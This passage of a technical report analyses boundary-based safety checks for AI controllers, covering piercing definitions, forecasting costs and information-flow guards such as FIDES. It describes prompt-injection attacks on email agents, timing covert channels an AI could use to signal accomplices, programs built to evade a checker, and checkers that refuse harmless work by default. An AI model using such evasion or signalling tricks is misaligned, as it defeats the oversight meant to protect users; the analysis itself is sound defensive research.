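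Beck and Ramstead also tried the algorithm on Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a swinging ball knocks another ball out of the far side of a row. Two labelings were common. In one, the moving balls were the object and the still ones were the environment. In the other, the still balls were the boundary, with the object on one side and the environment on the other. Beck and Ramstead don't claim that the labels have metaphysical significance, and they consider labels good if they help with prediction. That standard is reasonable for Newton's cradle, but a boundary check needs one settled answer about where a person ends.

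The algorithm in these experiments also had complete recordings, and it used later moments to help label earlier ones. A controller deciding whether to act has no recording of what comes next, so it would have to generate possible futures with its world model and look for the boundaries in them.

Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, adapted the algorithm for product design by adding requirements the object must meet. When the physical data are weak, these requirements mostly determine which boundary the algorithm finds, and when the data carry no information, they determine it completely. A cup designer may want this, but in a boundary check it would give the person who writes the requirements a lot of influence over what the check protects, which is similar to Bruineberg and colleagues' worry.

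Other results suggest that Markov blankets may not identify organisms. In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) simulated a chemical reaction in which spots grow, compete, divide and die. He measured the concentration of one chemical inside each spot and in a ring just outside it, then tested whether the two concentrations were independent given the state of the boundary.

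| What the observer knows | Dependence between inside and outside, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the boundary | 0.075 |
| The flow of both chemicals across the boundary | 0.130 |
| The concentrations of both chemicals at the boundary | 0.061 |

Knowing the flow made the dependence 73% stronger. Pearson explains that the flow depends on the difference between the two sides, so an observer who knows the flow can work out something about one side from the other. In a follow-up test, a band of the surroundings about as thick as a spot's radius removed nearly all of the dependence, but thinner bands did the same around empty patches of the same size. A thick enough blanket therefore exists around any region in this simulation, whether or not it contains a spot.

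Pearson tested dependence at a single instant, whereas infiltration concerns the next step, so spots that failed his test might still have low infiltration. His result still shows why the choice of variables in $P$ and $A$ matters. A designer who picks the obvious ones, such as the flow across a surface, may get a leakage figure that mostly reflects that choice.

A checker may also have to find more than one boundary. *A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes replacing the single blanket around an organism with many partly overlapping ones, for processes such as metabolism, sensing and repair. This may describe organisms more accurately, but a controller would then have to decide which blankets to guard.

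Dalrymple doesn't expect an algorithm to do all of this alone. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), he said he mainly intends for people to help build the world model, and that they could mark the things with boundaries as an extra layer on top of it. These markings would settle whose boundaries count and roughly where they lie, but the model would still have to predict where those boundaries will be later.

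### Piercing as prediction error

Critch shows that a rule that predicts a system's next inner state and action from $V$, $A$ and $P$ alone can be perfectly accurate only if infiltration is zero. Dalrymple, who credits Critch with the mathematics of boundaries, later made prediction error itself the test.

His definition, which he gave in the discussion under *Agent membranes/boundaries*, uses three models. One is a detailed physical model of the world. Another is a simplified model, $M$, in which people have boundaries and influences enter only through the normal channels. The third, $M^+$, has the same variables as $M$ but allows influences to cross the boundary in any way that improves its predictions. An action pierces a boundary if it causes $M$ to predict worse, compared with the best possible $M^+$, than it would have done without the action. One way to write this is

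$$\text{gap}(a) = \text{error of } M \text{ after } a \;-\; \text{error of the best } M^+ \text{ after } a,$$

with a piercing whenever $\text{gap}(a)$ is larger than $\text{gap}(a_0)$, where $a_0$ is not acting.

The comparison with $M^+$ excludes ordinary unpredictability. If a person changes their mind about lunch for no visible reason, both models make the same mistake, so the gap doesn't change. If someone else has drugged that person's water, only $M^+$ can use that fact, so the gap grows.

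The coin-toss example shows how close this is to infiltration. Suppose $M$ models the next inside state as a fair coin toss, so its error is 1 bit per step. When $q$ is 0.5, $M^+$ can use $E$ to predict correctly three times in four, which reduces the error to 0.811 bits. The gap between the two errors is 0.189 bits, the same as the infiltration. The results differ in the case where infiltration failed, with $q = 1$ and $E$ always 1. The inside is then always 1, so $M^+$ has no error, while $M$ still models a coin toss and has an error of 1 bit. The gap is therefore 1 bit, although the infiltration is zero. If $M$ keeps describing normal life instead of adapting to the leak, Dalrymple's definition detects the steady poisoning that Critch's measure misses.

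Getting this benefit requires more computation. The controller must use the detailed model to forecast what happens with the action and without it, translate both forecasts into the terms of the simplified model, measure the error of $M$ in each, and find the best $M^+$ for comparison. It never has to rate the outcome.

### Seven test cases

Dalrymple was replying to a reader who asked what counts as piercing and listed seven examples, including the destroyed food and the withheld cure mentioned earlier. The table gives Dalrymple's verdicts and what a controller would have to predict to reach them.

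| Action | Does it pierce a boundary? | What the controller has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking, which distracts someone | Probably not | Whether the sound stays within what ears and minds normally handle |
| Destroying all of someone's food sources | Almost surely not | Whether the person goes hungry in the way an ordinary model would expect |
| Keeping a cure from a dying person | Definitely not | Nothing about the disease, once someone has decided what counts as not acting |
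| Sealing an occupied house in concrete | Probably | Where the person could have gone otherwise |
| Giving someone free food that they would have bought | Probably not | Whether the food is normal and the person can refuse it |
| Offering a bad trade to someone who has just seen another party's advertisement | Definitely not | Whether the controller caused the weakness that the trade exploits |
| Offering the trade after showing the advertisement | Maybe | How the advertisement changes the person's decisions, and whether ordinary advertising does the same |

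The amount of prediction required varies a great deal. A controller can judge an ordinary remark knowing little more than how loud it is. In the cure example, it needs no medical forecast, because Dalrymple doesn't count failing to take a helpful action as an impact. Another reader asked whether this still holds if the disease is about to break through the boundary and the cure would stop it. That case is harder because the rule exists to protect boundaries.

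The concrete example departs most clearly from a contact test. The concrete touches only the house, yet Dalrymple counts it as a probable piercing because people can normally walk to a nearby street, and the simplified model would still predict that this person will. If the person was already a prisoner, he says, more concrete would add no error. The verdict therefore depends on what the person could otherwise have done, which a controller could not work out from the wet concrete alone.

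It is harder to see why destroying somebody's food is different. People can normally find something to eat, just as they can normally walk down the street. If the simplified model included that fact, destroying the food would increase its error as well. Dalrymple's answer makes sense if the model treats food as an input that may or may not arrive. But the verdict then depends on what the modeller chose to treat as normal, which is another form of the earlier problem of choosing a distribution. Another participant suggested that property rights might cover the case. The reader replied that the food belongs to a farmer, so the boundary crossed would be the farmer's.

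Advertising is a worse case of the same problem. An advertisement that affects people in the usual way causes no extra prediction error, because the model already predicts that effect. Dalrymple called this a weak point, since existing advertising is "already pretty bad". Under the definition, a manipulation can stop counting as a violation just by becoming common. Infection raises a similar problem, and one reader asked why a virus that a cell lets in should count as a violation when a nutrient doesn't. The definition can separate them if the model describes healthy cells, but a model of cells as they are would predict some infections too.

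Dalrymple suggested some extra rules for psychological harm. One is to forbid highly capable autonomous systems from communicating with people, and to have less capable AIs reject any proposed action that carries a meaningful message. This filter wouldn't have to predict how the listener would respond. Another is to test for deception, but the controller would then have to model people's beliefs, and Dalrymple admits that treating mental states as beliefs about the world isn't entirely accurate.

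### Harm without a crossing

Even with perfect forecasts, a checker would find no piercing in some serious harms. A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries* imagined that Bob wants to hurt Steve, while an AI protects Steve by enforcing boundaries. Bob knows what kind of minds Steve would care about, so he creates such minds and makes them suffer, without ever telling Steve. Nothing inside Steve's boundary changes, so no model of Steve becomes less accurate.

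The same reader argued that designers could patch this hole but not every hole a cleverer AI might find. This is a strong objection to relying on boundaries for protection against a hostile AI. It matters less if the aim is to stop an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone from doing damage while pursuing some other goal, as with the valve.

A commenter on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* described a larger harm, in which an AI automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining the machines. Many people die, although the AI hasn't broken into anything. The compilation's author answered that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft and so a violation. That might work if there was a promise, but it extends the idea of a boundary far beyond physical ones such as skin and fences.

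Another reader argued that if a definition draws boundaries tightly, it will be easy to describe ways of destroying somebody without crossing one. Boundaries wide enough to prevent this would, in the reader's view, have people crossing each other's boundaries constantly, and the idea would stop being useful. The reader offered no proof, and somebody else pointed out that a claim about every possible definition needs one. Judging by the seven verdicts, Dalrymple seems to have chosen to draw boundaries tightly.

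Tight boundaries leave a controller with less to predict because they don't protect people from some harms. A controller that follows Dalrymple's verdicts can ignore what happens to people it fails to cure, and it doesn't have to work out which distant events would grieve Steve.

### Safety as a property of whole futures

Dalrymple's larger plan, the Open Agency Architecture, gives forecasting an explicit role. People describe what they want in the formal language of a world model, with help from language models. Very capable AI systems, isolated from the outside world, produce plans for tasks of limited scope and duration. People use a plan only if they can verify that it meets the safety requirements, most of which forbid violating boundaries.

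The plan relies on Dalrymple's deontic sufficiency hypothesis, which *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* reproduces. "Deontic" means concerned with duties and prohibitions. Dalrymple hypothesizes that there is a set of features people can understand, each of which assigns a number to a possible course of events in the world model. Under the hypothesis, humanity is very probably safe from extinction and similar catastrophes if all these numbers are close to zero, and scientifically attainable technology can keep them at zero.

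These features apply to "finite trajectories", Dalrymple's term for courses of events with a beginning and an end, and not to actions. An action such as opening a valve has no score until the world model has predicted its consequences. The risk formula at the start of this report has the same structure.

Dalrymple's plan reduces the work of evaluating outcomes. According to a summary in the same compilation, he thinks that "we do not need to load much ethics or aesthetics" into the system to make the hypothesis true. He has never suggested that the system could do without predictions, and the plan requires a world model good enough for people to trust a verification based on it.

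The British government is funding work on this plan through its Safeguarded AI programme. As of February 2024, according to *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple had about £50 million for the following three years. He also said there that the formal definition of boundaries still needed work. It relies on a single clock ticking in equal steps for the whole world, which he called "clearly inadequate". He would prefer to record only which events can influence which others.

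The end of a plan's trajectory acts as the controller's horizon, so the features can't reflect anything that happens later. Whoever chooses the end point needs a rough idea of how long the slow crossings take, so that the trajectory is long enough to include them.

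## Is forecasting a crossing easier than scoring an outcome?

A controller that scores consequences averages $U(s)$ over the possible futures, and a controller that checks for delayed crossings averages $V(s)$. The second calculation is a special case of the first. Suppose a future is worth −1 if the action causes a violation in it and 0 if it doesn't. Then $U(s) = -V(s)$, and

$$\text{score}(a) = -\sum_s P(s \mid a)\,V(s) = -\text{risk}(a).$$

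The action with the highest score is then the one with the lowest risk. Once someone entered the two values, a program written to score outcomes could run a boundary check with no change to its code.

Researchers who verify software routinely use this reduction. *J-P* (Batz, Kaminski and colleagues, 2024), a paper on programs that make random choices, defines the probability of reaching a set of target states as an expected reward. Each target state has a reward of 1 and every other state has a reward of 0. The paper also adds a sink, a dead end with no reward, and sends each path there straight after its first target state. Without the sink, a path that spent ten steps in target states would collect 10, and the expected reward would no longer be a probability. In *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models* (2026), the formulas for the probability of reaching a target and for expected reward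 sum over the same paths, but the formula for expected reward also multiplies each path's probability by the reward collected along it.

### The valve with invented odds

Suppose the controller has only probabilities for how the solvent from its valve will move. Each day, solvent still in the soil has a 10% chance of reaching the well, a 30% chance of breaking down, and a 60% chance of staying where it is. The probability that it reaches the well within three days is $0.1 + 0.6(0.1) + 0.6^2(0.1)$, or 19.6%. With no time limit, the probability is 25%, because the solvent is three times as likely to break down as to reach the well.

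A boundary check needs no forecast beyond these three percentages. A controller that scores consequences also needs a forecast of how long the well would take to clear and a way to weigh production against drinking water. Suppose the batch is worth 20 points and each day of bad water subtracts 5. If the well takes 10 days to clear, the expected loss is 12.5 points and opening the valve is worthwhile. If it takes 30 days, the expected loss is 37.5 points and opening the valve isn't worthwhile. A boundary check with a risk limit of 1% rules out opening the valve in both cases.

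### What the controller can leave out

Scoring an outcome usually requires considering alternative actions, which a boundary check can skip. Lindner and colleagues analyzed this difference for a planner checking a finished plan. Under their utilitarian test, the planner may have to search every reachable state for a better one. They proved that this test is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time.

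The do-no-harm test from Lindner and colleagues is co-NP-complete, which most researchers believe makes it easier than scoring an outcome. To prove that a plan breaks the rule, it is enough to name a bad fact and a set of actions whose removal would have prevented it, and a computer can confirm this quickly. Finding that set is harder, since a plan with 20 actions has 1,048,576 subsets, and Lindner and colleagues call the test "surprisingly hard". If the plan is a single action, such as opening a valve, a computer only needs to replay events once without it.

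This saving disappears if the rule also forbids the controller from allowing preventable harm, as Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics does. The planner then has to check whether any plan would have prevented the harm, which makes the test PSPACE-complete again. Neyman's night-watchman would face the same problem, because its job is to stop other people's invasions.

A simulation can also end as soon as a crossing happens, since nothing later changes the answer. This helps least with harmless acts, because they lead to no crossing that would end the simulation early. A controller with a time limit has to simulate every harmless future up to that limit. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (2015) explains that, without a time limit, a simulated run can stop only when it reaches the target or has no new states left to reach.

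Stopping early has a drawback if some crossings are worse than others. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) defines a graded version of the calculation, in which each run gets the value of the first target state it visits. A designer could use it to treat a stab wound as worse than a trampled lawn. But if a robot trampled a lawn and then stabbed somebody, that run would get only the value for the trampled lawn.

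Forecasting a crossing probably saves the most computation by ignoring facts that don't affect whether a boundary is crossed. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts determine whether solvent reaches the well, such as whether it rains and whether the clay layer has a crack. These facts have $2^{10}$, or 1,024, joint states. If scoring the outcome involves thirty such facts, there are about a billion joint states. According to *Bayesian Inference by Symbolic Model Checking* (2020), a computer can find the probability of reaching a target by solving a set of linear equations whose size grows in proportion to the number of states. A laptop can solve 1,024 equations almost instantly, but a billion would require a lot of computation unless the model's structure lets the computer compress it.

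### Which facts are upstream?

Forecasting a crossing is sometimes only slightly easier than scoring an outcome. Stenseke gives a network of eight yes-or-no facts for a trolley problem. A public holiday affects how many operators are at the station. The holiday, the rain and the staffing affect whether the operators are stressed, and staffing and stress affect whether a trolley runs away. A runaway affects whether somebody pulls the lever, and the lever affects which of two groups the trolley is heading for. A controller that checks only whether the trolley is heading for one group can leave out the fact about the other, but this only reduces the joint states from 256 to 128.

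If the controller itself is deciding whether to pull the lever, it can do much better. Its own choice determines whether the lever is pulled, so it can ignore the five earlier facts, which in this network affect the trolley's course only through the lever.

That shortcut depends on the network being accurate. Stenseke's network has no arrow from the rain to the trolley's course. If wet rails could send the trolley the wrong way, a controller that ignored the rain would quickly get a wrong answer. Similarly, the price of maize can affect whether the family's boundary is crossed, if a high price leads a farmer to irrigate and the farmer's pump draws groundwater past the factory towards the well. Somebody has to know about the pump before they can decide whether to leave out the price of maize.

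Knowing what is upstream is therefore causal knowledge, and Stenseke points out that much of science consists of trying to get it. A boundary check lets a controller use a small model but doesn't supply the knowledge needed to choose one. A controller could start with a large model and cut it down, but somebody would have to build the large model first.

### Crossings that would have happened anyway

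The probability of reaching a target counts every future in which solvent gets into the well, including those in which another leak would have polluted it anyway. The risk formula counts only violations that the action causes, so the controller also has to predict what would have happened without the action.

*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, so a controller that scored only survival would rate them equally, but doctors prefer the first.

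Under an earlier definition of harm by Richens, Beard and Thompson, the first treatment harms nobody. The second harms 10% of patients, because half of those it kills would have recovered untreated. Beckers and colleagues define causation differently and compare each treatment with all the alternatives, including the other treatment. They conclude that the first harms 16% of patients and the second 20%. Both analyses use the same forecasts of who lives. A controller copying either analysis would need facts that aren't needed to calculate the survival score. No trial can show those facts directly, because nobody can observe how the same patient would fare under each treatment and under neither.

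Timing can also make a crossing hard to identify. Suppose the factory's solvent reaches the well on Tuesday and a neighbour's would have reached it on Friday. If the controller compares the well on Saturday with and without its own act, the water is bad both times, so the factory appears not to have caused the harm. The definition of causation in *Quantifying Harm* allows the controller to remove the factory's solvent while holding some facts as they actually were, such as the fact that the neighbour's solvent didn't spoil clean water. That gives the right answer, but the controller has to work out which facts to hold fixed, which it doesn't have to do when scoring the well's final state.

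### A needle controlled by a computation

Suppose someone asks the controller to switch on a device strapped to a stranger's arm. The device runs a program and pushes a needle through the skin if and only if the program outputs 1. Predicting whether the needle will cross the skin is exactly as hard as predicting the output, even though the physics is trivial and the controller can read every line of the program. If the program tests whether a 600-digit number has a prime factor ending in 7, the controller has to factor the number or find the answer some other way.

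Counting upstream facts doesn't help here. The program's output is a single yes-or-no fact, but a program with one kilobyte of memory has $2^{8192}$ possible memory states. A scorer would face the same difficulty if it took the stranger's arm into account, so replacing a full theory of value with a rule against needles doesn't make this part of the forecast any easier.

With no time limit, no method works for every such device. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) proves this for harm in general, using a very similar construction. For any program and input, one can write a second program that runs the first on that input and then, if it finishes, harms somebody. The second program does harm exactly when the first one finishes, so a checker that could always recognise harmful programs could also determine whether any given program finishes. Alan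 Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem.

A controller can run the program in isolation and watch it. If the needle is going to move, the controller will eventually find out, but otherwise it may wait forever without being able to confirm that the needle will never move.

Allowing only fast programs does not solve the problem, as Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) show in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. In their example, an engineer with a criminal past has written the software for a railway switch, and a robot guard has the source code. The guard should release her if the software never sends a trolley towards people working on the track, and detain her otherwise. She truthfully promises that the software always finishes in time proportional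 to the length of its input.

The guard still can't always decide, because its answer has to cover every possible input. Given an input of $n$ characters, the software could simulate the first $n$ steps of some other program and misdirect the trolley if that program finishes within those steps. Each run is short, but determining whether any input is dangerous requires determining whether the other program ever finishes. The same difficulty would arise with a medical device that is harmless in every day-long test but stays connected to a patient indefinitely.

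The check becomes possible if it covers only a fixed period. The controller can run the program for as many steps as the device could complete in that period, though with a similar processor it may need a year to check a year's operation. Sometimes reasoning about a program can replace running every step. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a machine with only six working states that takes more than $10^{36534}$ steps to finish. Nobody could have run that many steps, so somebody must have worked out the machine's behaviour by reasoning about it. Undecidability means that no single method succeeds on every program, but people or machines can still analyse many programs.

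*On Controllability of AI* (2020) makes the related point that the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues covers only arbitrary programs. This is a fair limit on their conclusion that nobody can contain a superintelligence, because engineers write most programs so that other engineers can follow them. The makers of an automated insulin pump, which doses a person according to a program's output, have every reason to keep that program simple. But a person or an AI trying to get a needle past the controller has reason to make the program hard to follow.

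*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) generalizes from the halting problem to claim that a machine can't determine in advance whether its own search for an answer will end. A designer can deal with this by giving the search a time limit and a default answer, and for a boundary check the obvious default is to refuse.

### Refusing whatever is too hard

*Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) describes the limits of checking programs against a rule, such as the boundary rule that an agent may use only approved APIs, the interfaces through which programs use each other's services. Ideally, a checker would always finish, never approve a program that breaks the rule (soundness), and approve every program that keeps it (completeness). No checker that predicts behaviour can do all three for arbitrary programs.

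A checker that refuses whatever it can't analyse in time gives up completeness, but it remains sound and always gives an answer. This is a valid response to the undecidability proofs, which don't show that a checker must let dangerous devices through. Adding more rules for approval will reduce the refusals but can't end them. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) extends the result in its title from the answers a program computes to its observable behaviour, such as the operations it carries out and what it publishes.

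A controller that blocks every act it can't analyse will block some harmless ones. Suppose people submit 1,000 devices, of which one is dangerous, and the controller can analyse 900 of the harmless ones. It will block the dangerous device and the other 99 harmless ones. In the railway example, a guard that never reaches a decision keeps an innocent engineer locked up for ever.

The boundary rule does not penalize these refusals. Turning down an insulin pump crosses nobody's boundary, so a controller that refused everything would have a risk of zero. An outcome scorer would at least count the patients who went without a pump. The designer of a boundary check has to limit refusals by some other means, which involves judging how much the blocked acts were worth.

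Designers can reduce the work of checking by requiring more from the people who submit devices. Englert and colleagues recommend that the makers of intelligent machines supply a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check. Checking such a proof is routine, though finding one may be hard. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose building AI systems only from operations already proved aligned, and requiring the systems to finish in a finite number of steps. A controller could apply the same policy to devices with needles.

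Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this kind of reply. They wrote that verification was available only for highly restricted programs, in applications such as train scheduling, and that a superintelligence useful enough to fight epidemics or poverty couldn't be so restricted. Their objection is stronger against proving a whole superintelligence safe than against a boundary check on one device, because the controller needs a proof only about that device and may reasonably require a simpler device.

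### Ruling out a rare crossing

Few real actions depend on a halting problem, but many carry a small chance of a serious accident. The simplest way to estimate that chance is to run the world model many times, with fresh random draws for the weather, the soil and everything else that is uncertain, and count the crossings. If a crossing has probability $p$, the chance that $n$ simulated futures all turn out clean is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a crossing that likely with 95% confidence, the controller needs enough clean futures to make this chance 5% or less. For $p$ equal to one in a million,

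$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.000001)} \approx 3{,}000{,}000.$$

Scoring an outcome can take much less computation than forecasting a crossing. The error in an average score shrinks with the square root of the number of futures sampled, and 95% of the time it is within 1.96 standard errors. To estimate the average to within a tenth of a standard deviation that often, the controller needs about $(1.96/0.1)^2$, or 384, futures.

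| Task, at 95% confidence | Simulated futures |
|---|---|
| Rule out a 1-in-100 crossing | 299 |
| Rule out a 1-in-10,000 crossing | 29,956 |
| Rule out a 1-in-1,000,000 crossing | about 3 million |
| Estimate the average score to within 1/10 of a standard deviation | about 384 |
| Estimate the average score to within 1/100 of a standard deviation | about 38,400 |

At one future per second, the scorer finishes in under seven minutes, but the boundary check takes five weeks, and the solvent reaches the well long before then.

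This is consistent with the reduction at the start of the section, since the two controllers are held to different levels of accuracy. A special case can't be harder than the general problem when both must be equally accurate. If a boundary check finds no crossing in 384 futures, it can rule out only crossings more likely than about one in 128. People might accept that for footprints on a lawn, and then the check takes no more work than the score. They would not accept it for deaths, where the check takes more work because they demand near certainty.

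The three million futures must also contain no crossings. Suppose the true probability of a crossing is one in ten million, a tenth of the limit. The sample still has a 26% chance of containing at least one crossing. If it does, the controller must either refuse a safe act or extend the test to about 4.7 million futures and find no further crossings.

Simulating a rare crossing in stages is more efficient than waiting for the whole sequence to occur in one run. Suppose solvent can reach the well only by escaping a trench, then getting through a layer of clay, then surviving the bacteria beyond it, and each step has a 1% chance once the one before has happened. The total chance is one in a million. The controller can simulate each step separately, starting the later ones from states that earlier runs reached. Ten thousand runs per step would estimate each 1% to within about a fifth of its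 value, for 30,000 runs in all. However, the method relies on knowing the route. If an old borehole bypasses the clay and nobody has put it in the model, the estimate will be precise but will omit the risk from the borehole.

If the model has only 1,024 states, the controller can skip sampling and solve the equations exactly, however small the probability is. Larger models may need approximations, and Stenseke mentions one that is fast for networks of causes if no conditional probability is close to zero. It would suit a crossing with several moderately unlikely steps better than one that depends on a single very unlikely event. A designer who expects the same decision to come up often could also do the three million runs once, in advance.

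Earlier evidence can replace some of the simulation too. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that existing knowledge is especially valuable when an event has never occurred in a sample, and that trying to be conservative by ignoring it can backfire. If what engineers already know about the site counts as much as two million simulated futures without a crossing, the controller needs only about a million more. But somebody has to justify the figure of two million, and an overconfident engineer could set it high enough to approve almost anything.

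Scoring loses its advantage when rare disasters dominate the score. Suppose ordinary outcomes differ by about one point, and a one-in-a-million crossing lowers the score by ten million points. The risk of a crossing then lowers the true average by 10 points, far more than anything else does. A sample of 384 simulated futures has only about a one-in-2,600 chance of including a crossing, so the estimated average will almost always look fine. The disaster also raises the true standard deviation to about 10,000 points, so an estimate within a tenth of a standard deviation could still be off by 1,000 points. The scorer would need about 384 million futures to estimate the average to within one point by plain simulation.

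## Can tracking what flows where replace the forecast?

A controller wouldn't need to simulate millions of futures if everything leaving the factory had to pass a guard. The guard could stop whatever shouldn't leave without working out where it would end up. In flow tracking, someone labels data or materials by where they came from, and a guard checks the labels at every exit. This suits computers well, because a program normally can't open a file or send a message without going through the operating system, which can block it.

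### Permission at each door

The simplest guard uses access control, a list of which programs may perform which operations on which objects. When a program tries to open a file, the guard checks the list and allows or refuses the request. It needs no world model and evaluates only the current request.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) presents such a guard for AI agents, which are language models that act by calling tools such as a web browser or an email program. Each tool comes with a list of the resources it needs, and the guard blocks access to anything else. In one example, a tool for looking up places on Google Maps secretly tries to contact a different address. The guard blocks the request because the address isn't on the list, without needing information about who owns it or what they want. The guard added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds.

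Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that access control can't stop a tool from misusing permissions it has. If an assistant may read its owner's diary and send email, it can email the diary to a stranger, because both requests are permitted.

A guard that stores a record of earlier requests can prevent this. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives the example of a rule against sending any message after reading a file. The guard allows messages until the first file is read and refuses them all from then on, so it needs to store only one bit. It still doesn't forecast anything, but the rule is crude because it also blocks harmless messages, such as an email about lunch from an assistant that has opened a cake recipe.

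### Labels that travel with the data

With labels, a guard can treat the recipe and the diary differently. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that labels the messages an AI agent handles, the results of its tool calls, and the data it passes to other tools. Each label lists who may read the data and marks the data as trusted or untrusted.

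When an agent combines data, the result's label keeps the restrictions from every source. If Ann, Bob and Carl may read one document, and Bob, Carl and Dina may read another, only Bob and Carl may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary.

FIDES checks the labels just before each tool call. Its confidentiality rule allows the agent to send data only to people permitted to read it. Its integrity rule forbids consequential actions, such as payments, if untrusted data could have influenced the agent's decision to take them.

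Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some emails and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains a prompt injection, an instruction to forward the top message in the mailbox to an attacker. Once the agent has read that email, FIDES treats everything in the agent's working memory as untrusted, so it blocks the agent from sending email to an outside address. FIDES doesn't have to detect the attack or predict whether the language model would follow the instruction.

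The integrity rule protects the agent's decisions from outside influence. Critch's infiltration measures that same influence, but an integrity label requires no probabilities because it records only that untrusted text was present. For boundaries around data, labels seem to avoid both valuation and prediction. Someone has to decide who may read each document, but the guard doesn't have to predict what readers will do with it.

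### The email at nine or ten

Suppose an assistant knows whether its company is about to be sold. It emails a client "Good morning" at nine if the answer is yes and at ten if the answer is no. The greeting is a stock phrase labeled public, so it passes a check on its contents at either hour. If the client knows about the arrangement, they learn the secret from the time of the email.

A more careful label on the greeting wouldn't help, because the greeting contains no secret data. This email would instead be forbidden by noninterference, the rule that the secret must make no difference to what outsiders see. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) explain in *Hyperproperties* that nobody can test for noninterference on one run of a program, because a run is acceptable only if the program has another run, without the secret input, that looks the same from outside.

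A guard that monitors the assistant can observe only the run in progress. Suppose it records an email sent at nine. If the assistant always writes at nine, the timing reveals nothing about the sale, but if it would have written at ten without a sale, the same email leaks that there was one. The steps are the same in both cases, so a guard that examines only those steps can't allow one and block the other.

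Clarkson and Schneider give another example, a program that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. It satisfies a rule that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. A second program that always outputs the secret bit breaks the rule, even though the first program could have produced any of its runs. Clarkson and Schneider call rules about whole sets of runs hyperproperties. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys methods developed since then to check them, but these too have to compare several runs.

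Schneider proved that a guard that monitors a program's steps and stops it before it breaks a rule can enforce the rule only if every breach becomes definite at some step of the current run. Such a guard can enforce "no sending after reading a file", because the breach is complete at the moment of sending. It can't enforce "every customer who pays eventually gets served", because the service could still come however long a customer has waited. It can't enforce noninterference either, because the evidence of a breach lies partly in runs that never happened.

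Boundary checks that count only the violations an action causes have the same difficulty. A record of the current run can't show whether the solvent would have reached the well without the action, and finding that out requires the kind of model that flow tracking is meant to avoid.

A guard can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule than necessary. Schneider points out that monitors built to prevent information flow all work this way. If the guard forbids the assistant to send anything after learning about the sale, the client gets no email in either case and learns nothing. But the guard also blocks every harmless greeting.

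### What FIDES guarantees, and what it costs

Costa and colleagues rejected full noninterference as too restrictive. It would essentially bar an AI agent from using any tool with publicly visible effects after using one that might have read a secret. An assistant that had looked at its owner's private calendar couldn't then post a public notice, even one unrelated to the calendar.

FIDES instead guarantees a weaker property called explicit secrecy. If the sequence of tool calls an agent actually made were repeated with different secret data, all the public results would have to stay the same. The guarantee doesn't cover what an observer could learn from the agent's choice of that sequence over another, or from timing and message size. The agent therefore can't put news of the sale into the email, but the news can still determine when the email goes out.

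This is a reasonable compromise against an outsider who wants to steal a document, since a greeting sent at one of two times reveals only one bit. It protects less well against an AI that is trying to signal to an accomplice, because fourteen such greetings can convey a four-digit PIN.

Labels can also make an agent less useful, because one untrusted email in its working memory can block every consequential action that follows. FIDES reduces this problem by storing the email elsewhere and giving the language model only a placeholder for it. The model can pass the placeholder to another tool without reading the contents. If it needs to know whether someone has requested a meeting, a separate language model with no access to tools can read the email and answer only yes or no. A malicious email could make that answer wrong, but a yes or no can't carry the email's instructions to the first model.

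Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. An ordinary agent without label checks fell to 152 attacks. With the checks, no attacks succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES, after Costa and colleagues corrected the benchmark's scoring by hand. But they had marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the checks had better labels than most designers could write in advance.

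The agents completed far fewer tasks with the checks in place. The table shows the share of tasks they completed using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, when nobody was attacking.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

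The ordinary agent with checks was just as secure, so the placeholders in FIDES matter mainly because they let the agent finish more tasks. The agent finished fewer tasks with them in travel, where the rules already allowed most of the necessary tools and GPT-4o had trouble using placeholders correctly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

A better model can't eliminate all of the failures. Many of the banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the integrity rule forbids if the file is untrusted. Costa and colleagues count these failures as intended, but they are false alarms for a user with a genuine bill to pay.

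### Labels that only get stricter

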